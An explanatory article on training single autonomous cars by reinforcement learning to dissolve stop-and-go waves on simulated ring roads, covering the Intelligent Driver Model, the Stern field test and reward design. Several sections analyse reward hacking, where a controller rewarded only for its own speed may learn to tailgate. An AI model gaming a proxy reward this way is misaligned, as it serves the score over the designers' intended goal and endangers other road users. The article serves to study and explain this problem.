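# Speed-only rewards, headway penalties and tailgating in reinforcement learning for traffic control

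## How can one car smooth traffic, and how is it trained to do so?

A stop-and-go wave is a band of slow traffic that travels backwards through a line of cars. Drivers brake when they reach it, crawl or stop, and speed up again as they leave. A lane change or a bottleneck can set one off, but a wave can also form on a clear road. These waves waste time and fuel. A single car that drives differently from the rest can remove them, and since about 2017 researchers have trained such cars by reinforcement learning, a method in which a computer program learns by trial and error to raise a numerical score called the reward. What the car learns depends heavily on how the reward is defined. A car rewarded only for its own speed can learn to tailgate instead of smoothing the traffic.

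### Jams with no obstacle

Yuki Sugiyama, a physicist at Nagoya University, and colleagues showed in 2008 that real drivers produce jams without any outside cause. They put 22 cars on a 230 m circular single-lane track and asked the drivers to go steadily at 30 km/h. The ring had no merges, exits or traffic lights, so any jam had to come from the driving. At first the cars flowed freely. Then, according to the Institute of Physics release *An accident?* (2008), the effect of one driver's change of speed travelled round the track and brought cars to a brief standstill. Plus' *Physical demonstration of mathematical traffic model* adds that some cars almost stopped while others sped up to 40 km/h to catch the car in front. On the same group's circuit, smooth flow could last roughly ten minutes before it broke down, according to *Metastability in the formation of an experimental traffic jam*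 by Nakayama, Fukui and colleagues (2009).

Traffic waves change with how crowded the road is. *Taming Spontaneous Stop-and-Go Traffic Waves* (Shen, Dai and colleagues, 2025) cites a follow-up experiment in which Shin-ichi Tadaki's team found this by varying the number of cars on a ring. The paper also reports waves in vehicle tracks from video of the US 101 highway in California, where a sudden lane change may start a wave that then stays mostly within one lane.

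Headway is the bumper-to-bumper distance to the vehicle ahead, in metres, and time headway is that distance divided by the follower's speed, in seconds. On Sugiyama's ring, each car had about 10.5 m of road. If the cars were 3.9 m long, the length Shen and colleagues use in their simulations, the headway was about 6.5 m, and the time headway at 30 km/h was roughly 0.8 s.

A car is tailgating when its headway is too short, given its speed and reaction time, to avoid a collision if the leader brakes. Suppose two cars travel at 9 m/s, the leader brakes to a stop, and the follower brakes just as hard but a second later. The follower covers 9 m in that second, so it needs a headway of at least 9 m, and 11 m is just enough. At 30 m/s, 11 m is a time headway of under 0.4 s, which would be dangerous tailgating.

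A line of cars is string stable if a disturbance shrinks as it passes from each car to the next, and string unstable if the disturbance grows into a larger wave. If one driver slows by 1 m/s and each driver behind slows by 10% more than the one in front, the 21st car behind slows by 7.4 m/s, close to the full speed of Sugiyama's traffic. If each driver slowed by 10% less instead, the 21st car would slow by only 0.1 m/s. On a ring, the disturbance then reaches the car that started it and goes round again.

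One car can smooth traffic on a single-lane ring because every disturbance has to pass through it. If that car shrinks disturbances by more than the other cars together enlarge them, the wave dies out.

### The field test

Stern, Cui and colleagues (2017) tested this with real cars in *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*. They copied Sugiyama's design with 21 or 22 vehicles, on a ring made slightly larger, 260 m around, to fit American cars. One vehicle was the University of Arizona's CAT Vehicle, whose speed a computer can control while a person steers. It was the controlled vehicle, the one car whose speed a policy or program sets or advises, which many papers call the ego vehicle. University employees drove the others. They were told not to tailgate, but also to "put an emphasis on catching up to the vehicle ahead" whenever a gap opened, so that they wouldn't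 smooth the wave themselves and spoil the comparison.

In each run, the team let a wave develop and persist for at least 45 seconds before switching the control on. They tried three ways of driving the controlled vehicle, all based on holding the average speed of the traffic. A car that does this covers the same distance in the same time as one that surges and brakes. When the car ahead speeds up, a gap opens, and when it slows, the gap closes without the controlled car having to brake. This spare headway absorbs the wave before it reaches the drivers behind.

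The first controller, FollowerStopper, takes a target speed from an outside observer and drives at that speed when the headway is long enough. If the car and its leader are moving at the same speed, the controller holds the target speed at headways above 6 m, blends in the leader's speed below 6 m, and commands a stop below 4.5 m. These thresholds rise when the car is closing in on its leader. At a closing speed of 3 m/s, the controller starts to ease off at 15 m. In the second run, a trained human driver did much the same by eye, holding a speed that an observer had calculated from the previous lap. The third controller, a "PI controller with saturation", works without an observer. It averages the car's own speed over the last 38 seconds, about one lap, and aims for that average, plus up to 1 m/s when the gap ahead is long.

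Stern and colleagues compared the stretch of each run in which the wave first appeared with the best stretch under control.

| Run | Who or what set the speed | Cars | Spread of speeds (standard deviation, m/s) | Fuel (litres/100 km) | Hard braking (events per car per km) | Throughput (cars/hour) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | FollowerStopper | 21 | 3.31 → 0.64 | 24.6 → 14.1 | 8.58 → 0.12 | 1,827 → 2,085 |
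| B | Trained human driver | 21 | 2.36 → 1.19 | 21.8 → 17.0 | 9.50 → 2.27 | 1,828 → 2,008 |
| C | PI with saturation | 22 | 3.85 → 1.74 | 29.0 → 20.9 | 9.66 → 2.47 | 1,755 → 1,711 |

These are single runs, and picking the best stretch makes the controllers look somewhat better than they are. Run C was also less successful than its smoother speeds suggest, because throughput fell slightly and a second wave formed while the controller was active, although the controller damped that wave too. Run A is the most convincing because the team kept changing the target speed and the traffic responded each time. At 7.5 m/s the wave almost vanished. At 8 m/s the target was faster than the surrounding traffic, so the controlled vehicle kept catching up with the car ahead and slowing down, and a wave returned. The spread of speeds more than doubled, from 0.64 to 1.56 m/s, but was still less than half the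 3.31 m/s of the original wave. The wave faded when the team returned the target to 7.5 m/s and reappeared when they switched the control off.

A ring is an artificial road, and on a real highway drivers can change lanes into any gap that the controlled vehicle leaves. Some evidence suggests that one car can still smooth traffic under these conditions. *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues, 2023) describes a test on the I-24 highway near Nashville in which one car, driving differently in one of four lanes, reduced the oscillations and the speed differences among vehicles.

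### A formula for human drivers

People designed all of those controllers by hand. Reinforcement learning instead finds a controller by trial and error. This takes far more trials than volunteers on a track could supply, so researchers simulate the other drivers. They usually use the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), with which Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing reproduced jams on German freeways in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations* (2000). The IDM calculates a car's acceleration from three things its driver can see: its speed *v*, its headway *h*, and the speed Δv at which it is closing on the leader (its own speed minus the leader's).

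acceleration = a × [ 1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (H/h)² ]

H = h₀ + vT + vΔv / (2√(ab))

The constant *a* is the acceleration of a car starting from rest on an empty road. The first subtraction, (v/v₀)⁴, reduces this acceleration as the car nears its desired speed v₀. If v₀ is 30 m/s, the reduction is less than 1% at 9 m/s and about two thirds at 27 m/s. The second subtraction, (H/h)², accounts for the car in front, where H is the headway the driver wants and h is the actual headway. If the two are equal, the term cancels all of *a*. If the actual headway is half the desired one, the term equals 4 and the car brakes hard.

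The desired headway H has three parts. The minimum gap h₀ is the space drivers leave when standing still. The product vT grows with speed and keeps the car T seconds behind its leader. The last part adds headway when the car is closing in on its leader, and it depends on *b*, the deceleration a driver finds comfortable. *Flow* (Wu, Kreidieh and colleagues, 2017) lists typical values of v₀ = 30 m/s, T = 1 s, h₀ = 2 m, a = 1 m/s² and b = 1.5 m/s². With these values, a driver at 9 m/s wants 11 m of headway behind a leader at the same speed, and about 7 m more if the car is closing at 2 m/s.

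Treiber and colleagues point out that the IDM never produces a collision under its own rules, because its drivers react to how fast they are closing on the leader as well as to the headway. When Wu and colleagues simulated 22 such drivers on a ring, stop-and-go waves formed much as they had in Sugiyama's experiment. Shen and colleagues argue, however, that a model of individual driving may not represent collective traffic well, and that simulations built on the IDM alone are weak grounds for predicting benefits on real roads.

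### The equilibrium speed of a 40-car ring

For any ring road and any number of identical drivers, there is one speed, called the equilibrium speed, at which all of them can travel evenly spaced without accelerating. To judge a controller, Wu and colleagues treat this as approximately the best average speed that a single controlled vehicle can bring about, and the speed of traffic with waves as the worst acceptable result.

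The IDM gives it directly. At equilibrium the acceleration is zero and so is the closing speed, which leaves

h = (h₀ + vT) / √(1 − (v/v₀)⁴)

If 40 cars, each 5 m long, are evenly spaced on a 640 m ring, each has 640/40 = 16 m of road, which leaves a headway of 11 m after subtracting the car's length. The 40 headways add up to 440 m however the cars are spaced. At low speeds the square root is nearly 1, so 2 + v is roughly 11, which gives a first estimate of 9 m/s. At 9 m/s the square root is 0.996, so 2 + v must equal 11 × 0.996, or 10.96. The equilibrium speed is therefore about 8.96 m/s, or 32 km/h, and the time headway is 1.23 s.

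The same calculation for 22 cars on a 260 m ring gives 4.82 m/s, the figure that Wu and colleagues report. It also agrees with results from *Cooperative Advisory Residual Policies for Congestion Mitigation*, in which Hasan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) simulated 40 cars on a ring measuring 628 m along its inner edge and 654 m along its outer edge. The inner length gives an equilibrium speed of 8.66 m/s, and their search for the best constant speed to recommend to the controlled vehicle found 8.65 m/s.

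These speeds are for simulated drivers. In the best stretch of Stern's run A, 21 real cars averaging about 5 m in length moved at a little over 7 m/s, while the IDM with its usual values would predict about 5.3 m/s. The drivers in Arizona were willing to follow more closely than the model's drivers are, so they drove faster on the same road.

Evenly spaced traffic on a crowded ring is an unstable equilibrium. Simulated drivers who start out evenly spaced drift into persistent waves. The controlled vehicle's task is to restore even spacing and maintain it.

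### Training the car

A few reinforcement learning terms describe this task, and Hasan and colleagues' ring is a convenient example. A human drives their controlled vehicle, and a computer advises the driver how fast to go.

The *state* is the information on which the computer bases its decision. It consists of the controlled vehicle's speed, its leader's speed and the headway between them, each divided by its largest possible value. The *action* is the speed to advise, picked from an evenly spaced list that runs from zero to a speed cap, A_max. In the main experiments, A_max was 35 m/s, nearly four times the equilibrium speed. The *policy*, the rule that turns a state into an action, is a neural network with two layers of 64 units. It is piecewise-constant, a type of policy that Mayuri Sridhar and Cathy Wu proposed in 2021, which means that it holds each piece of advice for a fixed stretch.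 The stretch was 50, 70 or 100 time steps in these experiments, because no human driver could follow a target that changed at every instant.

After each step, the simulation computes the *reward*, a number that scores that step. For the basic policy on this ring, the reward is the controlled vehicle's speed. Training aims to raise the total reward over time, with a *discount factor* making later rewards count for less. Hasan and colleagues use 0.99, so a reward one step ahead counts for 99% of its value, and one 100 steps ahead for about 37%. A constant speed of 9 m/s would give a discounted total of about 900.

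An *episode* is one trial, from a fresh start to a fixed end. For the first 900 steps, every car, including the controlled one, follows the IDM, which gives waves time to form. The policy then takes over for 3,000 steps, after which the simulation resets. Early in training, the policy's advice is close to random. The learning algorithm adjusts the network so that actions followed by higher total rewards than expected become more likely in similar states, then runs more episodes. This method doesn't require examples of good driving or a solution to the traffic equations.

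This research relies mainly on two pieces of software. SUMO (Simulation of Urban MObility) is a traffic simulator that models each vehicle individually, on anything from a plain ring to a whole city's streets, and lets outside programs read and change what the vehicles do. Flow, which Wu and colleagues built, connects SUMO to libraries of learning algorithms. It sets up the road, assigns a human-driver model or a learned policy to each car, passes the state to the policy and the chosen action back to SUMO, calculates the reward, and resets the simulation between episodes.

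Wu and colleagues used this set-up to train one controlled vehicle among 21 IDM drivers on rings between 220 m and 270 m long. The reward combined the average speed of all the vehicles with a penalty for acceleration. Training took six hours on three ordinary processors and used about six million samples. On the 260 m ring, the learned policies brought traffic close to its equilibrium speed of 4.82 m/s. FollowerStopper reached 4.15 m/s, the highest fixed target speed at which it could still remove the waves. One of the successful policies had only two layers of three units each and no memory, and its only inputs were the car's own speed and the relative position and speed of the car ahead.

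The reward in that experiment included every driver on the road, whereas the reward for the basic policy on the 40-car ring includes only one. Both are proxy rewards, which training maximises in place of the designers' intended objective, in this case fast and steady traffic for everyone. Because the learning algorithm has access only to the reward and not to the designers' intentions, a policy can score well on the proxy through behaviour that does badly on the intended objective. This is called reward hacking. Hasan and colleagues call the own-speed reward "mis-specified" for this reason, and they warn of tailgating.

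## Why would a car rewarded only for its own speed learn to tailgate?

A car rewarded only for its own speed shouldn't learn to tailgate on a single-lane ring, provided that training counts rewards far enough ahead. Because it cannot overtake, it gains very little by closing up on the car in front, and far more by getting the whole ring to move faster. It learns to tailgate if training gives almost no weight to benefits that arrive a minute later, or if the learning algorithm settles on close following early and never finds anything better. It learns to tailgate more easily on an open road, because the drivers who benefit when it smooths traffic are all behind it.

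### Where the speed-only reward came from

Sridhar and Wu (2021), in *Piecewise Constant Policies for Human-Compatible Congestion Mitigation*, designed piecewise-constant policies to give advice that a person could follow, perhaps from a phone app. A driver needs about 5 to 8 seconds to take in and act on a new instruction, so each instruction has to hold for at least that long. Sridhar and Wu simulated 22 cars on a ring, with small fluctuations just starting to grow. According to their own later summary, one guided car could stop the waves from building up when each instruction was held for up to 14 seconds. Cho, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Temporal Transfer Learning for Traffic Optimization with Coarse-Grained Advisory Autonomy*, give the limit from the same study as 24 seconds.

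Sridhar and Wu's policy gave accelerations as instructions, and its reward was probably the average speed of every car on the ring, as Hasan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023) describe it in *Towards Co-operative Congestion Mitigation*. They explain that Sridhar and Wu avoided speed advice because it has a trivial solution on a plain ring, where the policy can recommend one well-chosen speed forever.

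The speed-only reward appeared in a second paper from 2021. Sridhar and Wu, in *Learning to Dissipate Traffic Jams with Piecewise Constant Control*, call it a "local" reward and present it as a step forward from a "global" one, because a car can measure its own speed without any information from other cars. (One sentence in this second paper cites the first for the own-speed reward, so the history is a little muddled.)

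Two years later, *PeRP* (Hasan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2023) replaced accelerations with speeds, which drivers find easier to follow. The 2024 paper criticises the resulting version, which rewards a car for its own speed and has a list of speeds to choose from. In *PeRP*, the list had 18 speeds between zero and 35 m/s, about 2.1 m/s apart.

Holding an instruction makes close following riskier because the car acts on increasingly old information. If the advised speed turns out to be 1 m/s higher than the leader's, a 10-second hold uses up 10 m of headway, and the average headway on the 40-car ring is only 11 m. Li, Dong and Wu (2023), in *Integrated Analysis of Coarse-Grained Guidance for Traffic Flow Stability*, calculated how long a car can hold an acceleration before the traffic on a ring becomes unstable. They found that a stronger correction calms the traffic faster when the car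 can update it continuously, but does more harm when the car keeps applying it after conditions have changed.

In 2024, Hasan and colleagues wrote that the speed-only reward "encourages the policy to learn tailgating behavior" unless the speed cap is close to the ideal speed for the road. The reward counts only one vehicle, which is a good reason to distrust it but doesn't show that tailgating earns the most reward. Some arithmetic can test whether it does.

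### How much is closing up worth?

On a road without overtaking, a car can outrun its leader only by using up the headway between them:

distance the car travels = distance its leader travels + (headway at the start − headway at the end)

The reward at each step is the car's speed, and each step lasts 0.1 s, so the total reward over an episode is ten times the distance travelled in metres. A policy that maximises the undiscounted total therefore maximises distance.

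The episodes in the 2024 experiments last 3,000 steps, or 300 s. A car that starts with the average headway of 11 m and finishes right behind its leader's bumper gains 11 m on its leader. It can do this only once, because it would have to let the gap reopen before closing it again. If the car instead removes the wave and every car goes 2 m/s faster, the car and its leader each travel 600 m further in 300 s.

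A gain of 2 m/s is about the right size. On the 22-car ring in Sridhar and Wu's second paper, traffic with no guided car averaged 3.45 m/s, while the IDM with its usual values gives an equilibrium speed of 4.36 m/s. Waves therefore reduced those drivers' speed by about a fifth. The same proportional loss on the 40-car ring, where the equilibrium speed is 8.96 m/s, would be 1.8 m/s.

A car might gain more than 11 m, because some headways in a wave are much longer than average. If it started with 30 m in front of it, it could gain 30 m. But the free road on the whole ring adds up to only 440 m, so a car would gain less than 600 m even if it started with all of it ahead and the other 39 cars were packed bumper to bumper.

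A tailgating car also leaves more room for everybody else. If it gives up its whole 11 m gap, the other 39 drivers get an extra 0.28 m each. That would raise their equilibrium speed by about 0.27 m/s, taking each of them roughly 80 m farther over 300 s. This benefit depends on smooth traffic, which tailgating does nothing to create.

The same arithmetic, applied to each car on the ring, shows that the distances travelled by any two cars can't differ by more than 440 m. In an hour at 9 m/s each car covers about 32 km, so the fastest and slowest cars' average speeds are within 1.4% of each other. In *PeRP*, Hasan and colleagues chose to reward a car's own speed rather than the average speed of all vehicles because a car cannot observe every other vehicle, and they wrote that "the two definitions would produce similar policies". That is correct for a single-lane ring over a long enough time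 horizon.

### Gains that arrive a minute late

When the controlled car smooths traffic, it loses distance before it gains any. To absorb a wave it needs spare headway, which it gets by going more slowly than its leader for a while. The leader benefits only after the calmer traffic has worked its way back through all the other cars on the ring. If each driver responds about 1.5 s after the driver in front, that takes 39 × 1.5 s, or roughly 60 s, during which smoothing has no effect on the leader's speed.

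The value of the benefit therefore depends on whether the discount factor of 0.99 applies to each 0.1 s step or to each decision. If it applies to each step, a reward 60 s away is 600 steps away and counts for 0.99⁶⁰⁰, or 0.24%, of its value. If it applies to each decision, and the car holds each decision for 5 s, the same reward is 12 decisions away and counts for 89% of its value.

The table compares three changes in the controlled car's travel, in metres of discounted distance. The first is the distance gained by closing up by 11 m right away, at 2 m/s. The second is the distance lost by smoothing traffic, assuming the car drives 1 m/s slower for 20 s. The third is the distance gained from smoothing, when the car drives 2 m/s faster from the 60th second onward.

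| How later rewards count, over 300 s | Closing up | Holding back | Faster traffic after 60 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| All equally | +11 m | −20 m | +480 m |
| 0.99 per 5 s decision | +11 m | −20 m | +340 m |
| 0.99 per 0.1 s step | +8.5 m | −8.7 m | +0.05 m |

Smoothing is much better than closing up when rewards are discounted per decision. Its return would be nearly 900 m if the traffic ran forever instead of stopping at 300 s. With discounting per step, the return is five centimetres, and a car trained that way would do better to close up. This would be true even if the car had to give the headway back later, because a loss 30 s away counts for only 5% of its full value.

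The 2024 paper's description of its training suggests that rewards are discounted at each step. In its pseudocode, the simulation records a reward at every step within each hold, and the learning algorithm updates the policy from the full list of those rewards. The pseudocode in *PeRP* does the same, and *PeRP* gives the step length as 0.1 s. Neither paper writes out the discounted sum, so this isn't certain. If it is right, the 2024 diagnosis has a sound basis that the paper doesn't mention. The tailgating would come from combining an own-speed reward with a horizon of about 10 s.

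It would also be easy to fix by raising the discount factor. With the figures in the table, closing up and smoothing are worth about the same at a discount factor of 0.998 per step. At 0.999, the gain from smoothing is about 100 m, several times the distance given up for it. A discount factor so close to 1 makes learning harder, because the algorithm has to work out which of several thousand earlier steps produced a gain.

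### Training that gets stuck

Even when smoothing traffic would earn more reward, the learning algorithm may not find that policy. It changes the policy in small steps, so it can stop at a local optimum, a policy that no small change improves even though a very different one would earn more.

Close following could well be a local optimum. Suppose the car has learned to follow closely, and in one trial it happens to pick a speed 2 m/s lower for a single 5-second hold. It travels 10 m less and opens 10 m of headway. At the next decision it closes the gap again, and the traffic wave continues as before. The trial therefore gives the algorithm evidence against slowing down. Only a long run of decisions to hold back would remove the wave, and the first few would appear to reduce the reward.

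Hasan and colleagues describe the speed-only policies as "locally optimal" and say these policies fail in less constrained environments. They trained five policies for every setting and kept the best, because the outcome depends heavily on how the algorithm balances trying new actions against repeating ones that have worked.

Cho and colleagues found the same unreliability when they trained advisory policies for many different hold times. Performance varied erratically across hold times, although the tasks are closely related. They addressed this by training policies for a few selected hold times and using them, without further training, for the others. This solved the whole range of tasks more reliably than the methods they compared it with. When a policy trained for a different hold time beats one trained for the task, the reward can't explain the weaker result, because a better policy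 existed and training failed to find it. A single training run that ends in tailgating is therefore weak evidence about the reward. Distinguishing a bad reward from an unlucky run would take many runs with different rewards and the same algorithm.

### What the trained policies actually did

The speed-only reward has produced good traffic on a ring. In their second paper, Sridhar and Wu made the task harder by starting the 22 cars in two clusters, so that a severe jam had formed by the time the policy took over, 120 s into the simulation. With a new instruction every 0.1 s, the average speed rose from 3.45 m/s to 4.3 m/s, almost the equilibrium speed, and the waves disappeared. The average speed stayed above 4.2 m/s when each instruction was held for up to 5 s, and above 4.0 m/s when it was held for up to 10 s, although minor waves remained with 8-second holds.

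This is direct evidence against the idea that rewarding a car for its own speed must lead to tailgating, but it is weaker than it looks because the simulation restrained the car. The guided car used the IDM to approach each target speed, and did not always reach it "due to safety considerations". The IDM keeps its own distance from the car ahead, so even a policy that always chose a higher target speed would have had trouble following very closely. Sridhar and Wu also experimented with a penalty for sharp changes in acceleration and reported the best model they obtained, so the speed term may not fully explain the result.

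In *PeRP*, Hasan and colleagues removed some of this protection by setting the controlled car's minimum gap to zero. The policy had to avoid collisions through its choice of speed, and a collision ended the episode with no reward. On the 40-car ring, speed-only policies advised simulated drivers who followed the advice imperfectly. The average speed of all the cars was 7.9 m/s with 1-second holds, 8.2 m/s with 2-second holds, 7.5 m/s with 5-second holds and 6.4 m/s with 10-second holds. The best constant speed was 8.65 m/s. The policies had no collisions with 2-second or 5-second holds.

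The paper's table has no figure for the same ring without advice, so the gain is hard to judge. If waves slow these drivers by a fifth, as on the smaller ring, unguided traffic would average about 7.1 m/s. By that rough estimate, the policies with shorter holds improved the traffic and the policy with 10-second holds made it worse.

Hasan and colleagues also trained policies that could change their advice at every 0.1 s step, and these did only slightly worse than policies that held their advice for 1 second. This result is hard to reconcile with the discounting argument. When each decision lasts one step, discounting per step and discounting per decision are the same, and the paper reports a single discount factor, 0.99, for its policies. By the arithmetic above, these policies should have tailgated instead of smoothing the waves.

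One possible explanation is that the car avoids following closely because a crash would forfeit its future reward. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, driving the rest of an episode at 8 m/s earns 80 m of discounted distance, and a collision forfeits all of it. Closing the gap to the car ahead gains 8.5 m, so it lowers the expected reward once it adds more than about a one-in-ten chance of a collision. A car that can't change its speed for 5 s runs roughly that risk when it follows closely. A policy that keeps a long headway to avoid crashes will also absorb waves, whether or not that increases its own reward. This is a conjecture, and it works better for long holds than for 0.1 s steps, where the car can correct a mistake almost at once.

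Hasan and colleagues tested the speed-only policies in a driving simulator in 2024. Drivers complained that the advice jumped between extremes or told them to go slowly for the whole trial. One participant, using the policy with 10-second holds, felt responsible for the congestion and was stressed because there were no cars in front. Another called a speed-only policy "a little too safe". The drivers were describing the opposite of tailgating, even though these policies had the high speed cap of 35 m/s, the condition under which the paper predicts it.

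The jumps in advised speed, however, could lead to tailgating. When a policy advises 30 m/s in traffic moving at 8 m/s, the driver can only speed up until the car ahead gets in the way, and anyone who took the advice literally would end up very close behind it. So the policies may have encouraged tailgating at some moments and excessive caution at others. Headways for the controlled car would show whether they did, but the paper reports only the car's average speed and the spread of its speeds, which could be the same whether the car follows closely or keeps well back.

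The 2024 paper also describes the reward it criticises inconsistently. It first defines the old reward as the controlled vehicle's speed. A page later, it introduces a replacement that includes the speed of all vehicles and describes that term as the only one in the old reward. This inconsistency matters less on a single-lane ring, for the reason the same group gave in 2023, and the 2023 statement is more convincing there than the 2024 diagnosis. Tailgating remains a real possibility with a short horizon or an unlucky training run, but the published results contain little sign that it was the usual outcome.

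### Roads where the wave does not come back

Hasan and colleagues describe the ring as an approximation of an infinite highway, since no cars enter or leave. The approximation fails for the question of what a car gains by smoothing traffic. A wave on a ring comes back to the car that could have removed it, whereas on an open highway it travels backwards, away from that car, and doesn't return.

The 2024 diagnosis is correct for a long single-lane road with no overtaking. Drivers in the IDM respond only to the vehicle ahead, so the controlled car can't change how far its leader travels, which is the first term in the formula for distance. It can change only its headway. The car therefore earns the most reward by closing up as far as it can without crashing, whatever the discount factor. The benefits of smoothing, however large, all go to the drivers behind, and the speed-only reward doesn't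 count them.

Overtaking and bottlenecks give a car more ways to gain by delaying other drivers. Suppose a merge lets one car through every 2 s. A driver who passes ten queueing cars and pushes in gets through 20 s sooner, and each of the ten gets through 2 s later. The total delay hasn't changed, but a reward for the car's own speed reflects only the 20 s. If pushing in also makes someone brake and leaves the merge empty for 2 s, every car in the queue behind loses another 2 s.

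Wang, Zinat Matin and Delle Monache (2024) give an example of the reverse in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Adaptive Speed Controllers in Mixed Autonomy Condition*, where one car slows down and the traffic as a whole speeds up. They model traffic as a fluid that moves more slowly where vehicles are denser. The controlled vehicle is a moving bottleneck that others can pass only at a reduced rate. A policy observes the density along the road and sets the vehicle's speed. The reward combines the lowest flow anywhere on the road, the vehicle's own speed, and a penalty for uneven speeds.

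In a stop-and-go wave, the trained policy cut the controlled vehicle's average speed by 27% and raised the overall average speed by 17%. The vehicle hung back, leaving lighter traffic ahead of it, where the wave died out. On a single-lane ring, the two averages could not differ this much for long. A reward based only on the vehicle's own speed would give the policy no incentive to slow the vehicle down in this way.

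Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment with different weights on the three parts of the reward. Speeds and flows in the table are in the model's own units.

| Weights, in the order printed | Controlled vehicle's speed | Average speed of traffic | Average flow | Unevenness of speeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 0.332 | 0.332 | 0.206 | 0.122 |
| 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 | 0.244 | 0.391 | 0.238 | 0.043 |
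| 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 | 0.268 | 0.418 | 0.243 | 0.058 |
| 0.1, 0, 0.9 | 0.211 | 0.371 | 0.235 | 0.032 |
| 0.9, 0, 0.1 | 0.298 | 0.246 | 0.186 | 0.095 |

The last row is the most interesting, but the order of its weights is uncertain. The paper's formula puts the weight on flow first and the weight on the vehicle's own speed second. However, the paper describes the setting 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 as emphasising flow, which suggests that the table lists own speed first. The results also fit that order better, since the last row has the fastest controlled vehicle of the four trained policies and the lowest flow.

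If so, the last row shows what happened when own speed made up nine tenths of the reward. The average speed of the traffic was 26% lower than with no control. The paper similarly describes a policy that put the vehicle's speed first, which could still break up the wave but set off new disturbances by changing speed suddenly. The controlled vehicle itself went 10% slower than it would have gone by keeping pace with uncontrolled traffic, so training had failed to find the best policy for its reward. The same conclusion holds under the other reading of the weights, because flow was also 10% lower than with no control.

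## Why do policies that follow closely fail when conditions change?

A car that follows closely is safe only as long as the car in front never slows down much. On a simulated ring road with gentle drivers, this can hold throughout training, so a policy may follow at 3 m, earn a good reward and never crash. Once drivers brake harder or a car changes lanes ahead, 3 m is too little space to stop safely.

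A paper may call a policy fragile because the policy keeps a dangerously short headway, or because it handles traffic badly outside the conditions it learned in. These failures have different causes. A short headway is dangerous whether an engineer designed the controller or an algorithm learned it. Narrow training can make a policy perform badly even when it keeps a long headway, and the result may be slow traffic with no added danger.

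### How much headway a delay uses up

A follower that brakes as hard as its leader, but later, needs a headway of at least its speed times its delay to avoid a collision. At 8 m/s with a 1 s delay, that is 8 m. If the leader brakes to a stop, a follower that starts 11 m behind stops 3 m short of it, and a follower that starts 3 m behind hits it. If both vehicles brake at 6 m/s², the collision happens just as the follower starts to brake, when it is going 6 m/s faster than the leader.

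If the leader has better brakes, the follower needs more room:

headway needed = speed × delay + (speed² / 2) × (1 / follower's deceleration − 1 / leader's deceleration)

If the leader can brake at 8 m/s² and the follower at only 4 m/s², the second term adds 4 m, and 11 m is no longer enough.

Most of the time, though, the leader doesn't stop. If it slows by 2 m/s and the follower does the same a second later, the headway shrinks by only 2 m. With a 1 s delay, a 3 m headway is long enough for any drop of less than 3 m/s, so close following can look safe in training. *EnduRL* (Poudel, Li and Heaslip, 2023) compared simulated drivers with real ones on the I-24 highway. With the IDM, 92% of accelerations were between −0.5 and 0.5 m/s². On the highway only 68% were, and the rest ranged as far as 3 m/s² in either direction. A late follower can make up for the delay by braking harder than the leader,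 unless the leader is already braking as hard as a car can.

A close follower is also bad at smoothing traffic. If the leader slows by 2 m/s for 5 s and then recovers, a follower that holds its speed loses 10 m of headway. A car that starts with 11 m of headway can hold its speed without affecting the drivers behind it, but a car with 3 m would hit its leader after 1.5 s, so it has to brake and passes the disturbance on to the cars behind it.

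### When a disturbance grows from car to car

Whether the disturbance shrinks or grows on the way depends on the headway and on how the follower reacts. Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019), in *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, describe a following car with a simple linear law:

acceleration = k₁ × (h − h₀ − Tv) + k₂ × (leader's speed − v)

Here *h* is the headway, *v* the car's own speed, h₀ the gap at standstill and *T* the time headway the car aims for beyond that gap. The constant k₁ sets how strongly the car corrects a wrong headway, and k₂ how strongly it reacts to a difference in speed. Korbmacher, Khound and Tordeux (2025), in *Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems*, give a general condition for string stability. For this law, without any delay, it reduces to

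k₁T² + 2k₂T ≥ 2

Suppose k₁ = 0.5 per s², k₂ = 0.5 per s and, for simplicity, h₀ = 0. At 8 m/s, a headway of 11 m gives T = 1.375 s. The left side is then 0.95 + 1.37 = 2.32, so a line of such cars is string stable. If the first car's speed swings by 1 m/s every 10 s, the swing shrinks by 22% at each car, to 0.3 m/s after five. With a headway of 3 m, T is 0.375 s and the left side is only 0.45. The same swing then grows by 33% at each car, to 4.1 m/s after five.

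Delay makes the stability condition harder to meet. If the car receives its headway and its leader's speed θ seconds late, the right side rises from 2 to at least 2 + 2θ(k₁T + k₂). With a delay of a quarter of a second, it is at least 2.59, and even the line of cars with 11 m headways is unstable.

A car that keeps a fixed distance at every speed has T = 0, so the left side is zero whatever the gains are. Some designers give up strict string stability to keep gaps short. *Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control with Constant Distance Gaps for Retrofitted Legacy Vehicles* (2026) takes this approach and simulates 30 vehicles to find where the expected growth in overshoots along the line reaches physical or safety limits.

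IDM drivers also fail the test, but only narrowly. The left side is about 1.5 for them at the equilibrium speed of the 40-car ring, so their waves form slowly.

The discussion so far describes a line of identical cars, but a ring with one controlled vehicle has only one close follower. Suppose each of the other 39 drivers enlarges a disturbance by 2%. Together they multiply it by 2.2 each lap, so the controlled vehicle has to cut it by more than half to remove the wave. If the controlled vehicle instead enlarges the disturbance by a third, the growth per lap rises from 2.2 times to 2.9. A jam forms at either rate. A lone tailgater on a ring therefore harms traffic mostly by failing to remove a wave that would have formed anyway.

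### Measurements on commercial cruise control

Adaptive cruise control holds a chosen speed and slows the car to keep its distance from the one in front. The commercial systems that researchers have tested did not use reinforcement learning, so the tests are evidence about headways and slow reactions but not about rewards.

Gunter and colleagues tested seven 2018 car models from two manufacturers over more than 1,200 miles of driving. Each test car followed a lead car through planned changes of speed, and the team fitted the linear law above, with a delay, to the recordings. All seven models were string unstable at both the shortest and the longest following setting. With the fitted constants, the left side of the condition lies between 0.3 and 0.9, far below 2 even before accounting for delay.

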